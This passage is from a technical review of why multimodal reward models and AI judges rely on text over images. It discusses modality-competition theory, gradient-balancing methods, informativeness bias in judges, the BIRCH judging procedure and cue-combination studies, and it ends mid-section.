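$$X^r = M^r z^r + \xi^r, \qquad r = 1, 2$$

Each column of $M^r$ is the pattern for one class. The vector $z^r$ mixes a few of these patterns, and $\xi^r$ is noise. Usually the true class's pattern has a large weight in the mixture. With a small probability $\mu_r$, its weight is too small to identify the class, and channel $r$ is "insufficient" for that example.

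The network uses late fusion, which means that it processes the channels separately and combines them only at the end. Its score for class $j$ is

$$f_j(X)=\sum_{l=1}^{m}\Big[\phi\big(\langle w_{j,l,1},X^1\rangle\big)+\phi\big(\langle w_{j,l,2},X^2\rangle\big)\Big]$$

Each class has $m$ neurons per channel, and their weights $w$ start at small random values. The activation function $\phi$ is zero for negative inputs, grows as the $q$-th power of small positive inputs, with $q \ge 3$, and is linear for larger ones.

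In the first phase of training, a small difference between the channels can become a large one. Let $\Gamma$ be the largest overlap between a class's pattern and any of the neurons for that class. While $\Gamma$ is small, each step increases it by roughly a constant times $\Gamma^{q-1}$, so larger overlaps grow faster. For example, if $q=3$ and the two patterns are equally strong, the overlaps might start at 0.011 for the text and 0.010 for the image. By the time the text's overlap reaches 1, the image's is only about 0.1, so the text's overlap has gone from 10% larger to about ten times as large.

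In the second phase, the winning channel's neurons reach the linear part of the activation function and the loss starts to fall quickly. The shared error that could have trained the losing channel disappears, and that channel's overlap stays near its random starting value until training has almost converged.

In Huang and colleagues' analysis, a network trained on channel $r$ alone has a test error close to $\mu_r$. The joint network's test error is close to $p_1\mu_1 + p_2\mu_2$, where $p_r$ is the probability that channel $r$ wins the race for a class. Suppose the text is insufficient for 5% of examples and the image for 15%, and the text wins 70% of the classes. The joint network then fails on about 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 15% = 8% of examples, while a text-only network fails on about 5%. Both have zero training error, so the problem doesn't show up in training accuracy.

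The winner depends partly on the strength of each channel's signal and partly on the random starting weights, so even a much weaker channel has some chance of winning. Because the channels compete separately for each class, the theorem describes a network that relies on text for some classes and on images for others. Explaining evaluators that neglect images for every class requires something more, such as a text channel that consistently learns faster.

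The proof also assumes single-layer encoders, a fixed output layer, orthogonal patterns, and a very large number of classes. Huang and colleagues support the proof with an experiment on classifying items from text and images, in which jointly trained encoders learned worse features than separately trained ones.

### How long the single-channel phase lasts

If the network learns the second channel eventually, the length of the delay matters. Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2024), in *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, calculated it for networks without nonlinear activations. Call the channel that the network learns first A and the other B, and let $t_A$ and $t_B$ be the times at which the network has half-learned each. For a two-layer network with late fusion,

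$$\frac{t_B}{t_A}=1+\frac{\lVert\Sigma_{yx_A}\rVert-\lVert\Sigma_{yx_B}\rVert}{\lVert\Sigma_{yx_B}-\Sigma_{yx_A}\Sigma_A^{-1}\Sigma_{AB}\rVert}$$

$\Sigma_{yx_A}$ and $\Sigma_{yx_B}$ measure how strongly each channel varies together with the target. $\Sigma_A$ is the covariance of channel A with itself, and $\Sigma_{AB}$ is its covariance with channel B. The numerator is the difference between the channels' signals, and the denominator is what remains of B's signal after the network fits everything it can with A.

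Let the target be $x_A + x_B$, with standard deviations of 2 for $x_A$ and 1 for $x_B$. If the channels are uncorrelated, the two signals are 4 and 1, and the ratio is 1 + 3/1 = 4, so the network takes four times as long to learn B as to learn A. A correlation of 0.5 between the channels reduces the denominator to 0.75 and raises the ratio to 5. At a correlation of 0.9, the denominator is 0.19 and the ratio is almost 17. With perfect correlation, the network never learns B, as in the redundant example at the start of this section.

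Smaller starting weights lengthen both times without changing their ratio. In the uncorrelated example, a starting scale of 0.01 gives $t_A$ = 1.15 and $t_B$ = 4.6, in units of one over the learning rate. A scale of 0.0001 doubles both. In deeper networks that combine the channels partway through, the ratio also depends on the starting scale.

The delay between learning one channel and learning the other depends heavily on the depth at which the network combines them. A linear network that combines them in its first layer learns both at almost the same time. Zhang and colleagues tested this in five-layer nonlinear networks that received two images of a handwritten digit, one of which might be noisy. The ratio was 1.3 when the images were combined in the first layer and 6.4 when they were combined in the last. Their linear theory suggests that this is because the weights in the shared layers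 have already grown while learning the first channel, which speeds up learning of the second.

That is mildly reassuring for current evaluators. Most process the picture in a separate encoder, then pass it with the words through the many layers of a language model. The theory implies that this design has a shorter single-channel phase than late fusion does. But earlier fusion can also do worse. On a task where only one channel needed a nonlinear computation, early-fusion networks sometimes failed while late-fusion networks always succeeded.

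If training ends during the delay between learning the first channel and learning the second, the network never learns the second. Zhang and colleagues trained late-fusion networks on two 50-dimensional channels. With 700 examples, the networks learned both channels and generalised well. With 70, they began to overfit the first channel before they had learned the second. Stopping at the lowest test error therefore produced a network that used only one channel, and training for longer led to overfitting. The network doesn't necessarily learn the more useful channel first, because the order depends on $\lVert\Sigma_{yx}\rVert$ and not on how much each channel contributes to the target.

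### Competition for neurons

In *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse*, Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue instead that a channel is lost because the layers that combine channels put features from several of them on the same neurons. If a useful text feature shares a neuron with a noisy image feature, the network can't suppress the noise without losing the text feature. It keeps both, and the noise cancels the benefit of any useful features in the image.

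They derive a lower bound on the fraction of neurons that mix channels. For $m$ encoders of equal size, the bound is $1 - 1/m$, or one-half for two channels and two-thirds for three. They attribute the mixing to gradient descent's tendency to find solutions that use few independent dimensions.

On this account, the neglected channel already has an error to learn from, so training for longer shouldn't help, but keeping its noise separate should. Chaudhuri and colleagues do this by distillation, training the neglected channel's encoder to produce representations like those of the surviving channel. A faster version adds a small network that learns to identify which channel a representation came from, and trains the encoders to make it fail. They found that both methods prevented collapse on hospital records and on digits paired with sound, without any change to the layers that combine the channels.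 These models are again fairly small, but researchers could test the account's distinct prediction on an evaluator.

### Slowing the faster channel

If the leading channel uses up the error, slowing it down is the obvious remedy. *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced OGM-GE, the best-known method for doing this. The paper starts from the observation that a joint model can beat both single-channel models and still contain undertrained encoders. On VGGSound, a collection of clips of 309 kinds of sound event, the joint model's audio and visual encoders both performed worse than encoders trained separately, and the drop was larger for the visual encoder.

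The method assumes that the model's output is a sum of an audio part and a visual part. For each batch of training examples, it does the following:

1. It computes the probability that each part alone gives to the correct class, and adds these up over the batch to get $S^a$ for audio and $S^v$ for vision.
2. It calculates the discrepancy ratios $\rho^a = S^a/S^v$ and $\rho^v = S^v/S^a$.
3. It sets a damping coefficient for each encoder $u$:

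$$k^u=\begin{cases}1-\tanh(\alpha\rho^u) & \text{if } \rho^u>1\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

4. It updates the encoder's parameters using the damped gradient $k^u g^u$ plus random noise $h^u$:

$$\theta^u \leftarrow \theta^u-\eta\,(k^u g^u+h^u)$$

The developer chooses $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, to control the strength of the damping. Training on random batches makes gradients noisy, and some of that noise seems to help models generalise. Damping a gradient also reduces its noise, so OGM-GE adds Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the ordinary batch noise.

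In an example batch of four clips, the audio part gives the correct classes probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, which add up to 3.0. The visual part's probabilities add up to 1.5. The audio ratio is therefore 2, and with $\alpha = 0.3$ the audio coefficient is $1-\tanh(0.6) = 0.46$. The visual coefficient stays at 1. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a noise draw of 0.1, an audio parameter with a gradient of 2.0 decreases by 0.001 × (0.46 × 2.0 + 0.1), or about 0.0010, instead of 0.0020.

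The method speeds up the slower channel only indirectly, by leaving more error for it to learn from. If we applied a constant coefficient of 0.46 to the text weight in the opening example, the image's share of the prediction would rise from 10% to about 19%. The coefficient also changes rather abruptly. With $\alpha = 0.3$, it drops from 1 to 0.71 when a channel goes from just behind to just ahead.

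OGM-GE would be difficult to use unchanged on a current reward model. Words and image patches mix in every layer of a transformer, so the final score has no separate text and image parts to compare. A developer would have to estimate each channel's contribution another way, such as by blanking one channel at a time.

### What changes with pretrained transformers

Most of this theory concerns small networks trained from scratch, but evaluators start from large pretrained models. Huang and colleagues leave pretrained encoders out of their analysis. They suggest that pretraining works well because it extracts good features from every channel, which is roughly what competition between channels prevents.

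Attention could cause a similar problem in a different way. A transformer combines its inputs by taking weighted averages, with each weight set by comparing a "query" vector with the "key" vector for that piece of input. In *RollingQ*, Ni, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe a self-reinforcing cycle in which a channel with better features gets more attention. Because the attention weight also scales the gradient that flows back through that channel, its encoder improves faster and the channel gets still more attention.

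Researchers trained a model to classify actions from sound and video, using a four-layer transformer backbone with weights pretrained on images. The model paid most of its attention to the sound, although a video-only model was more accurate than a sound-only one. When they replaced the sound with random noise, the model's attention stayed on the audio channel. Combining sound and video by attention scored 67.0%, slightly below the 68.0% from simply joining the two sets of features.

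RollingQ breaks the cycle by rotating the query towards the keys of the neglected channel whenever the imbalance gets too large. Accuracy rose to 69.3%, and the attention weights tracked much more closely whether the sound was noise (the correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.78). But replacing the sound with full-strength noise still lowered accuracy by 28.7 points, compared with 32.3 without RollingQ, so the model depended on sound nearly as much as before. These results are evidence that competition between channels can persist despite some pretraining and a transformer architecture, though the theoretical analysis covers only a single attention layer.

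*Look on Demand* (2026) found that a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, gives more attention to the text than to the image when it begins its answer to a science question. The paper argues that this weakens the image's influence on the output and leads to misleading updates of the vision encoder. That would fit the cycle Ni and colleagues describe, but attention measured after training can't show how the imbalance arose.

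In *Second-Order Multi-Level Variance Correction for Modality Competition in Multimodal Models*, Lu and Armour (2026) trained versions of Janus and Emu3 with 400 and 600 million parameters. Both are unified autoregressive models, which generate text and images piece by piece. Gradients from the image-generation task varied far more from batch to batch than those from the text task. With AdamW, the standard optimiser, the noisy image gradients dominated the updates and text understanding suffered. A modified optimiser improved both tasks and reached the same loss after 3.1 billion tokens instead of 4.5 billion.

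*Pareto LoRA* (Wei, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite imbalance in Emu2, a pretrained model with 37 billion parameters. During fine-tuning on three of four tasks, text gradients were larger than image gradients in most layers of the language model. Image quality suffered more than text quality. Rebalancing the gradients raised the image-quality score on one task from 1.67 to 2.12 out of 5, about the same score as a model fine-tuned only on images.

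The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since one concerns the variance of the gradients and the other their size. Language pretraining may also explain part of the difference, as Emu2's backbone began as a text-only model. But in both studies, separate losses for generating text and images compete for the same parameters, so a model that masters the text task still has its full image loss to learn from. The argument about a shared error applies only to a reward model, which has one loss for one verdict. Gradient size may also be the wrong thing to correct. In *Reassessing Global Gradient-Norm Imbalance in BLIP Fine-Tuning Across Physical Domains*, Naseer, Azhar and Mahapatra (2026) found that balancing gradient sizes in a pretrained captioning model did not reliably improve the captions.

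Other studies of large-scale training mainly test whether images harm text performance. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) found that adding video to 520 billion tokens of text did not harm text performance and slightly improved it on one measure. The paper suggests that the unusual style of image captions, not vision itself, causes most of the conflict. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the text loss rose slowly when the developers added images and sound to a pretrained language model. This happened when the training data mixed text with other channels but not when it was nearly all one or the other, as we would expect if the channels' gradients interfere. Neither finding shows whether text stops a model from learning about images.

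*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compared a ready-made vision encoder with one trained from scratch. The two did equally well when the language model was also trained from scratch. When the language model had already learned from a trillion tokens of text, the ready-made encoder fell behind, mostly on charts, reading text in images, and questions that depend on visual detail. The paper's hypothesis is that the language model "already leans on text" and has trouble reshaping the encoder's features. If so, pretraining the language model can favor text over images in joint training, rather than stop the two channels from competing.

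### The gap between the proofs and a reward model

If pretraining gives the text a head start, the simple model predicts that the image will contribute even less. If the text in the opening example began with a weight of 0.2, the error would start at 0.4 instead of 1, and the image would end up supplying 0.04 of the prediction instead of 0.1. This could explain why text wins so consistently, even though Huang and colleagues' theorem predicts that the winning channel will vary. But a reward model's vision encoder is pretrained too, and none of these studies measures which head start matters more when a developer adds a scoring layer and trains on preferences.

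A more serious gap is that the proofs don't cover how a reward model uses the picture. Each channel in the late-fusion networks adds its own contribution to the output, but in a reward model the picture matters only through its fit with each answer, which depends on both channels at once. This fit is probably slower to learn than a telltale phrase, which would make crowding out worse.

Crowding out still requires a text cue in the data, but the optimisation view also predicts that the same preference pairs should produce different evaluators if the training procedure changes. Developers could check this by recording a reward model's accuracy with and without images throughout training, along with the gradient that reaches its visual pathway. If the account is right, accuracy without images should rise first, and the visual gradient should then shrink on pairs the model can already rank from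 the text. Slowing learning in the text pathway should make the finished model rely more on the image.

The account is harder to apply to a judge that is only prompted, not trained to judge, because any competition between channels must have happened during its general training. Much of that training consists of tasks, such as describing a picture, that a model can't do from the text alone.

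## The case that judges can read the image but let the text decide

Reward models learn text-only shortcuts from preference datasets built for judging. A prompted judge hasn't trained on such a dataset, so those shortcuts can't fully explain its behaviour. It can also describe pictures fairly well. Zou and colleagues attribute its behaviour to how developers pose the judging task and to the judge's own tendencies. In their account, the judge can read the image but tends to choose the answer with more information, even if that information is false. If they are right, a different judging procedure should improve the verdicts without retraining or a better vision encoder.

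### How little the image adds to accuracy

Zou and colleagues define the image reliance score as a judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it:

$$\text{IRS} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with image}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without image}}$$

They measured it on two benchmarks. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the larger one in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, using images and instructions from 14 datasets and answers from six models. Six members of that team labelled which answers were better. The other benchmark, VL-RewardBench, keeps only pairs that several small models got wrong.

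| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, without image | With | IRS | VL-RewardBench, without image | With | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.46 | 66.45 | 0.99 | 57.92 | 61.12 | 3.20 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64.94 | 66.92 | 1.98 | 53.71 | 56.25 | 2.54 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 62.46 | 65.28 | 2.82 | 55.44 | 59.46 | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.32 | 56.21 | 2.89 | 42.63 | 44.76 | 2.13 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.96 | 58.95 | -1.01 | 46.31 | 48.83 | 2.52 |
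| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.48 | 65.35 | -0.13 | 54.13 | 56.01 | 1.88 |

The image never adds much more than 4 points, and two of the judges do slightly better without it on the first benchmark. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so developers can now use stronger judges than those in the table.

A score near zero can hide many changed verdicts, as in the earlier example of 100 pairs. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models whether phrases such as "kicked the bucket" were literal or figurative in a given sentence, and told them to ignore any picture. Attaching a picture changed about 20% of the labels, but agreement with human annotators stayed between 53.7% and 54.7%. The picture was irrelevant by design, so this experiment can't show whether judges use relevant images well.

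### When the richer answer is wrong

To find out what the judges rely on instead, Zou and colleagues looked at informativeness, meaning how much an answer adds to the shortest adequate reply, such as explanations, background or examples. They gave GPT-4o each question and both answers, without the image, and had it pick the more informative answer. This splits a benchmark into pairs where people preferred the more informative answer and pairs where they preferred the less informative one. In the second group, the more informative answer usually contains a mistake about the image.

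Informativeness bias is a judge's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second. A judge that was equally reliable on both would score zero. These are the results on MLLM-as-a-Judge:

| Judge | Accuracy when the richer answer is better | Accuracy when it is worse | Informativeness bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 |
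| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 |

When the richer answer is the worse one, accuracy drops by 40.6 to 59.0 points for the first four judges, and all five do worse than chance. Based on these figures, GPT-4o picks the richer answer in about 82% of pairs, whereas people preferred it in 68%.

The benchmark's overall accuracy hides this problem because the richer answer is usually the better one. A rule that always picked it would score 68%, slightly more than any of the eight judges that Zou and colleagues tested. When they resampled the benchmark so that the richer answer was better in only half the pairs, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%. They regard this as closer to the judges' real ability, which seems too strong, since there is no reason to treat an even split as the natural one. But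 the original split isn't fixed either, because training a policy on such a judge's scores could make pairs in which the richer answer is worse more common.

The judges do use the image, though, since removing it increased their informativeness bias by as much as 18.6 points. Suppose a judge's bias grows by that much while its overall accuracy stays the same. If the richer answer is worse in 32% of pairs, the judge's accuracy must fall by 12.6 points on those pairs and rise by 6.0 points on the rest. Its image reliance score would be zero, even though the image had been correcting many mistakes.

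The informativeness labels are another weak point, because they come from GPT-4o, which is also one of the judges. Human annotators who repeated the task on 100 pairs from each benchmark agreed with GPT-4o on 91% and 94% of them, so the labels aren't arbitrary. But the labelling prompt also includes relevance and conciseness as criteria, so the "richer" answer is the one that looks better to a reader who can't see the image. The split is good evidence that judges prefer such answers, but weaker evidence that the answers look better because they contain more information rather than because they sound more fluent or confident.

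Zou and colleagues also corrected what they considered errors in the human labels before running their tests. In one example, the annotators had preferred an answer that counted 27 flags to one that said there were too many to count, and the correction reversed that preference. Corrections towards the more cautious answer may well be right, but they would tend to increase the measured bias.

### Asking the judge the question directly

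A large informativeness bias doesn't prove that a judge can read the image. A judge that couldn't see the image would do best on this benchmark by always choosing the more informative answer, and its bias would be 100 points. The claim that judges neglect what they can see therefore depends on the direct-question test, as in the park bench example.

Zou and colleagues give several more examples. Phi-4-multimodal preferred a caption that called a black laptop silver, although it had described the laptop as black in its own caption. GPT-4o, when asked what was written at the top of the left page of an open book, gave the correct title. As a judge, it rejected the answer with that title and explained that the title was on the right page, where the wrong answer had placed it. In that case, the text seems to have changed how the model described the image, not just how much weight it gave the image.

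Park and colleagues measured how often two 7-billion-parameter judges let the text decide even though they could read the image. They used pairs of answers in which the wrong answer's only fault was a visual error. When a judge chose the wrong answer, they checked whether it could answer the original question about the image.

| Judge | Wrong verdict, wrong direct answer | Wrong verdict, correct direct answer | All wrong verdicts |
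|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B after training on visual errors | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

Slightly more than half of the untrained judges' errors fit the claim that the judge can see the answer but doesn't use it. Misreading the image is nearly as common, so fixing only the judging procedure would leave many errors in place. The middle column is also somewhat too high, because lucky guesses on the direct question count as correct readings. Training on visual errors reduced misreadings by 46% and failures to use a correct reading by 29%.

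A correct direct answer also proves less when the candidate answers are long, because it shows that the model can find one fact, and a judge may have to check many. The judge might know that the laptop is black and still be unable to tell whether the cat's ears are up. If a judge checks each claim correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will check every claim in a five-claim answer correctly only 59% of the time.

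Occasionally, a judge writes that it is setting the image aside. Lee and colleagues replaced a financial report with a picture of elephants. The judge recognised that the picture was unrelated, but wrote that this didn't affect whether the answer completed the task. It then assessed only the answer's internal consistency, even though the numbers it needed were in the missing report.

The gap between answering and judging can also appear in text-only evaluation. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) describes a case in which GPT-4 answered a question correctly and then misjudged the same answer. This suggests that part of the problem is a general weakness in judging, which looks like neglect of the image when the relevant fact is in a picture.

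### What the rubric rewards

Judging prompts usually list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria. Only accuracy clearly requires the image, and a judge can form an opinion on the other five from the text alone.

Suppose that a judge scores six qualities, including accuracy, from 1 to 5 and adds the scores. A plain, correct answer gets 5 for accuracy and 3 for each of the other qualities, for a total of 20. A detailed answer with an invented central fact gets 1 for accuracy and 4 for each of the others, for a total of 21. The false answer wins even though the judge detected the error. Real judges don't usually add up scores like this, but their prompt doesn't include an instruction that a false answer should lose however detailed it is.

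The rubric can't be the whole explanation, because the human annotators worked from the same criteria and evidently treated some errors as disqualifying without being told to.

Asking only about accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge et al., 2025) had 25 models compare answers on one criterion at a time. On open-ended tasks, when the criterion was freedom from visual and factual errors, GPT-4o agreed with people on 65.75% of pairs and GPT-5 on 75.69%. The pairs are deliberately difficult, since the benchmark excludes any on which three strong judges agreed about overall quality. Some of the models' mistakes are presumably failures to see the relevant detail.

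In many pairs from the same experiment, people preferred one answer on some criteria and the other on the rest. On about a third of these open-ended pairs, GPT-4o picked the same answer on every criterion. The model's overall impression of which answer is better seems to carry over into its judgments of particular qualities, including accuracy. If so, rewriting the rubric will help only as far as it makes the judge check the claims before forming that impression.

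### Why length does not account for the effect

Richer answers tend to be longer, and judges are well known to prefer long answers. Zou and colleagues measured length bias the same way as informativeness bias, by comparing accuracy when the longer answer was better with accuracy when the shorter one was. For GPT-4o, length bias was 32.9 points and informativeness bias was 59.0. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the figures were 9.9 and 40.6. They also used a prompt that tells the judge not to let length influence its evaluation.

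To remove the effect of length, they had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition or wordier phrasing, without adding information. They then kept only pairs whose answers were within five words of each other. Informativeness bias on MLLM-as-a-Judge fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o, from 52.9 to 40.2 for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Length therefore accounts for some of the bias, but most of it remains.

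Earlier work on text-only judges supports this conclusion. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) separate the amount of information in an answer from qualities such as correctness and consistency. They pasted the same answer three times in a row, which tripled its length without adding information, and a GPT-4 judge preferred the original. Asking the answering model for more detail made its answers win more often, and asking it to be concise made them win less often.

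The result for repeated answers also exposes a flaw in the padding experiment. If judges dislike repetition, padding makes the plainer answer less attractive for reasons unrelated to information. This would lower a judge's accuracy when the plainer answer is better and raise it when the richer one is, and both changes increase the measured bias. GPT-4o's true bias at equal length is therefore probably somewhat smaller than 44.6 points. Shortening the longer answer without removing any facts would be a useful check, since any distortion should lower the measured bias instead.

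### BIRCH: correcting the answers before comparing them

A judge that can answer the question correctly could do so first, then use its own answer as a reference. When Zou and colleagues tried this remedy, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 31.8% when the richer answer was worse, but fell from 85.3% to 80.7% when the richer answer was better. Overall accuracy dropped slightly.

A short reference leaves out true details. In one case, the question was what some red street signs meant. Both candidates correctly said that vehicles could not enter, but the better one added that the signs stood at the start of the street. GPT-4o's reference answer didn't mention where they stood, so GPT-4o treated the detail as speculation and chose the other answer.

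Their method, BIRCH, builds the reference out of the candidates themselves. In their main illustration, one candidate identifies an aircraft as a Boeing 747, which the picture doesn't establish. The procedure is as follows:

1. The judge checks each candidate against the image. It corrects errors, removes unsupported claims and explains the removals. Here, it changes "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" and notes that it can't confirm the exact model.
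2. It merges the two corrected answers into one reference, which Zou and colleagues call an anchor. The anchor keeps the valid details from both candidates, along with the note about the model.
3. It compares the original candidates with the anchor, while still seeing the image and the question. The claim about the Boeing 747 now conflicts with a written statement, so it no longer counts as useful extra detail.

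The first two steps take a single call to the model. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, the method improved every judge's accuracy:

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Own answer as reference | BIRCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.1 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3 | 63.2 | 75.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 67.6 | 69.2 | 73.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 66.2 | 71.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0 | 58.0 | 61.5 |

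Across both benchmarks and all eight judges, the gains ranged from 2.6 to 9.8 points. Because the models' parameters stayed the same, this is probably the best evidence that judges can read more of the image than they use. The gains were also larger for models with stronger vision, as we would expect if the method draws on an ability that the ordinary prompt does not use. Having the judge write a general caption of the image first made almost no difference (65.8% for GPT-4o), so the gains seem to come from checking the particular claims that the candidates make.

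A weaker preference for rich answers can't be the only reason BIRCH works. That change alone would lower accuracy on pairs where the richer answer is better, but GPT-4o's accuracy on those pairs rose from 85.3% to 90.1%. The extra step evidently helps the judge examine the image more carefully in general.

BIRCH roughly doubles the time needed for a verdict. On one graphics processor, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B took 7.47 seconds per pair with BIRCH and 3.87 without it. The extra time matters little for a benchmark but a great deal for reinforcement learning, which may require millions of verdicts.

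Much of the bias also remains. When the richer answer was worse, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 19 points but only to 45.3%, which is still below chance. Sometimes the anchor is wrong. In a question about a social media star's likes, GPT-4o failed to correct "5.2 million" to "5,200 million" and then picked the answer with the wrong figure. In another case, the anchor was accurate, but the judge still preferred the more detailed of two answers about a balloon, although that answer omitted what the balloon was filled with.

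### Erasing detail inside the model

BIRCH changes the procedure around a model. In *The Cost of Language*, Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) instead altered the internal representations of text and images to see which the model depends on more. They tested seven open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on six visual tasks from BLINK, a multiple-choice benchmark with questions such as which of two points is nearer to the camera.

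A model represents each word fragment or image patch, called a token, as a long vector $x$. Paruchuri and colleagues collected such vectors from 2,000 ordinary photographs with a fixed prompt and sorted them into 256 clusters, separately for text and images. They then moved each token towards the centre $\mu_k$ of its nearest cluster:

$$x' = \mu_k + \alpha\,(x-\mu_k)$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ changes nothing, while $\alpha = 0$ replaces each token with its cluster's centre, which keeps the token's general type but loses the detail. For example, a patch of red brick might become a generic patch of wall.

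Erasing detail from the text lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for erasing it from the image. Text erasure lowered accuracy more in 37 of the 42 combinations of model and task, image erasure did so in one, and the two tied in four. Two of the models did slightly better on average without the visual detail.

This is weaker evidence of neglect than it might appear, because the erased text included the question and the answer options. No model could do the task without them, however well it read the picture. On a separate test with yes-or-no questions, erasing the text reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score to 50%, exactly chance. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore describe their result as a measure of relative dependence, not as proof that language has a harmful influence.

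They also erased the text at the models' 12th layer and the image at the 16th, and the choice of layer matters a lot. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, erasing visual detail lowered the score by 22 points when done at the vision encoder's output, but by only 2 points at the 16th layer. The model therefore needs visual detail at the start. By the middle layers, it may already have moved the visual information it needs into the text tokens, in which case erasing the image tokens there would do little harm even to a model that had used the picture well.

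The study's correction method runs the model twice, once normally and once with blurred text, and exaggerates the difference between the outputs. With a fixed setting, this improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 3.3 points. When Paruchuri and colleagues chose the strength of the blurring using other tasks, the average gain across the seven models was only 0.9 points, and two models got worse. The method amplifies whatever the detailed text contributes, so even its successes don't clearly show that text had been overriding the image.

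None of these models was acting as a judge. A judge's prompt contains two full answers as well as a question, which gives the text more chance to influence the output, but this experiment can't separate that influence from the model's need to know what it is judging. A version for judges could leave the question and rubric intact and erase detail only from the candidate answers or only from the image, at the same layer. If judges let the text decide, erasing detail from the answers should change far more verdicts than erasing it from the image, even on pairs where the image shows which answer is right.

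## The case that a channel read poorly should count for less

Low reliance on an image or a recording, which the explanations so far treat as a fault, may be the right response to a channel that the evaluator reads badly. Anyone who combines several measurements should give the noisy ones less weight, and an evaluator that does this can look as if it is ignoring the channel.

### Two readings of one quantity

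Suppose that a text and an image each give a reading of the same quantity, with independent errors that average zero. The most accurate weighted average gives each reading a weight proportional to the inverse of its variance. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, use this rule as a yardstick for models:

$$w_{\text{text}}=\frac{1/\sigma_{\text{text}}^2}{1/\sigma_{\text{text}}^2+1/\sigma_{\text{image}}^2}$$

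If the text reading has a standard deviation of 1 and the image reading 3, the inverse variances are 1 and 1/9, so the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. A text reading of 10 and an image reading of 14 combine to 10.4.

The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 0.95, compared with 1 for the text alone. A removal test on this ideal estimator would therefore show almost no effect. Equal weights would raise the standard deviation to 1.58, worse than ignoring the image.

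People seem to follow a similar rule. Ma and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Ernst and Banks, who found that people combine sight and touch according to how reliable each is.

The rule assumes that both readings measure the same thing, but in judging they often don't. If a caption calls a laptop silver, the caption is the claim being judged, and a blurry photograph doesn't make it more credible. The rule fits better when the text comes from a separate source, such as a transcript or another model's label.

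### How models weigh conflicting sources

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four open models questions for which a passage and an image supported different answers. They blurred the images and replaced random words in the passages, then fitted this formula to the models' preferences:

$$s=\beta_T e_T+\beta_V e_V+\pi_0$$

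Here $s$ is the log-odds of the text's answer over the image's. The terms $e_T$ and $e_V$ measure how far each source shifts the log-odds on its own, and $\pi_0$ is the model's preference with neither source. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are constant for each model and dataset. Barua and colleagues fitted them on inputs with at most one degraded source, then predicted the preferences on new inputs with both degraded. The formula explained 80–86% of the variance for three models and 69% for the fourth. A rule that followed the more confident source did much worse.

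On clean inputs, the text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the visual evidence, but two of the models gave the visual evidence more weight. Suppose the text evidence is 4 with a weight of 0.6, the visual evidence is −2 with a weight of 1, and there is no prior preference. Then $s = 0.6 \times 4 - 1 \times 2 = 0.4$, and the model favours the text's answer with a probability of 60%, even though it weights the image more heavily.

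So a model can follow the text without being biased towards it, but this doesn't make its choice correct. A model that reads clear pictures badly will have weak visual evidence by definition, and the conflicts in this experiment had no right answer.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares how six models and an ideal observer estimate the position of a marker on a ruled line from an image and a sentence that gives a range. All six models gave the image more weight when it was more reliable, but the weight rose only 11–82% as steeply as it should have. When the ruler was removed, the image was hard to read but still informative, and five models gave it an average weight of 0.00–0.07, compared with an ideal of 0.02–0.20.

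Models can also give too much weight to a channel they read poorly. On a task about distances in a maze, GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect from text alone, but Ma and colleagues found that it did not discount its poorer reading of the image enough. Models seem to rely more on the channel they read better, but often not by the right amount.

### Six audio judges and a wrong label

The most direct test on evaluators comes from Park, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*. They tested six audio judges under three protocols:

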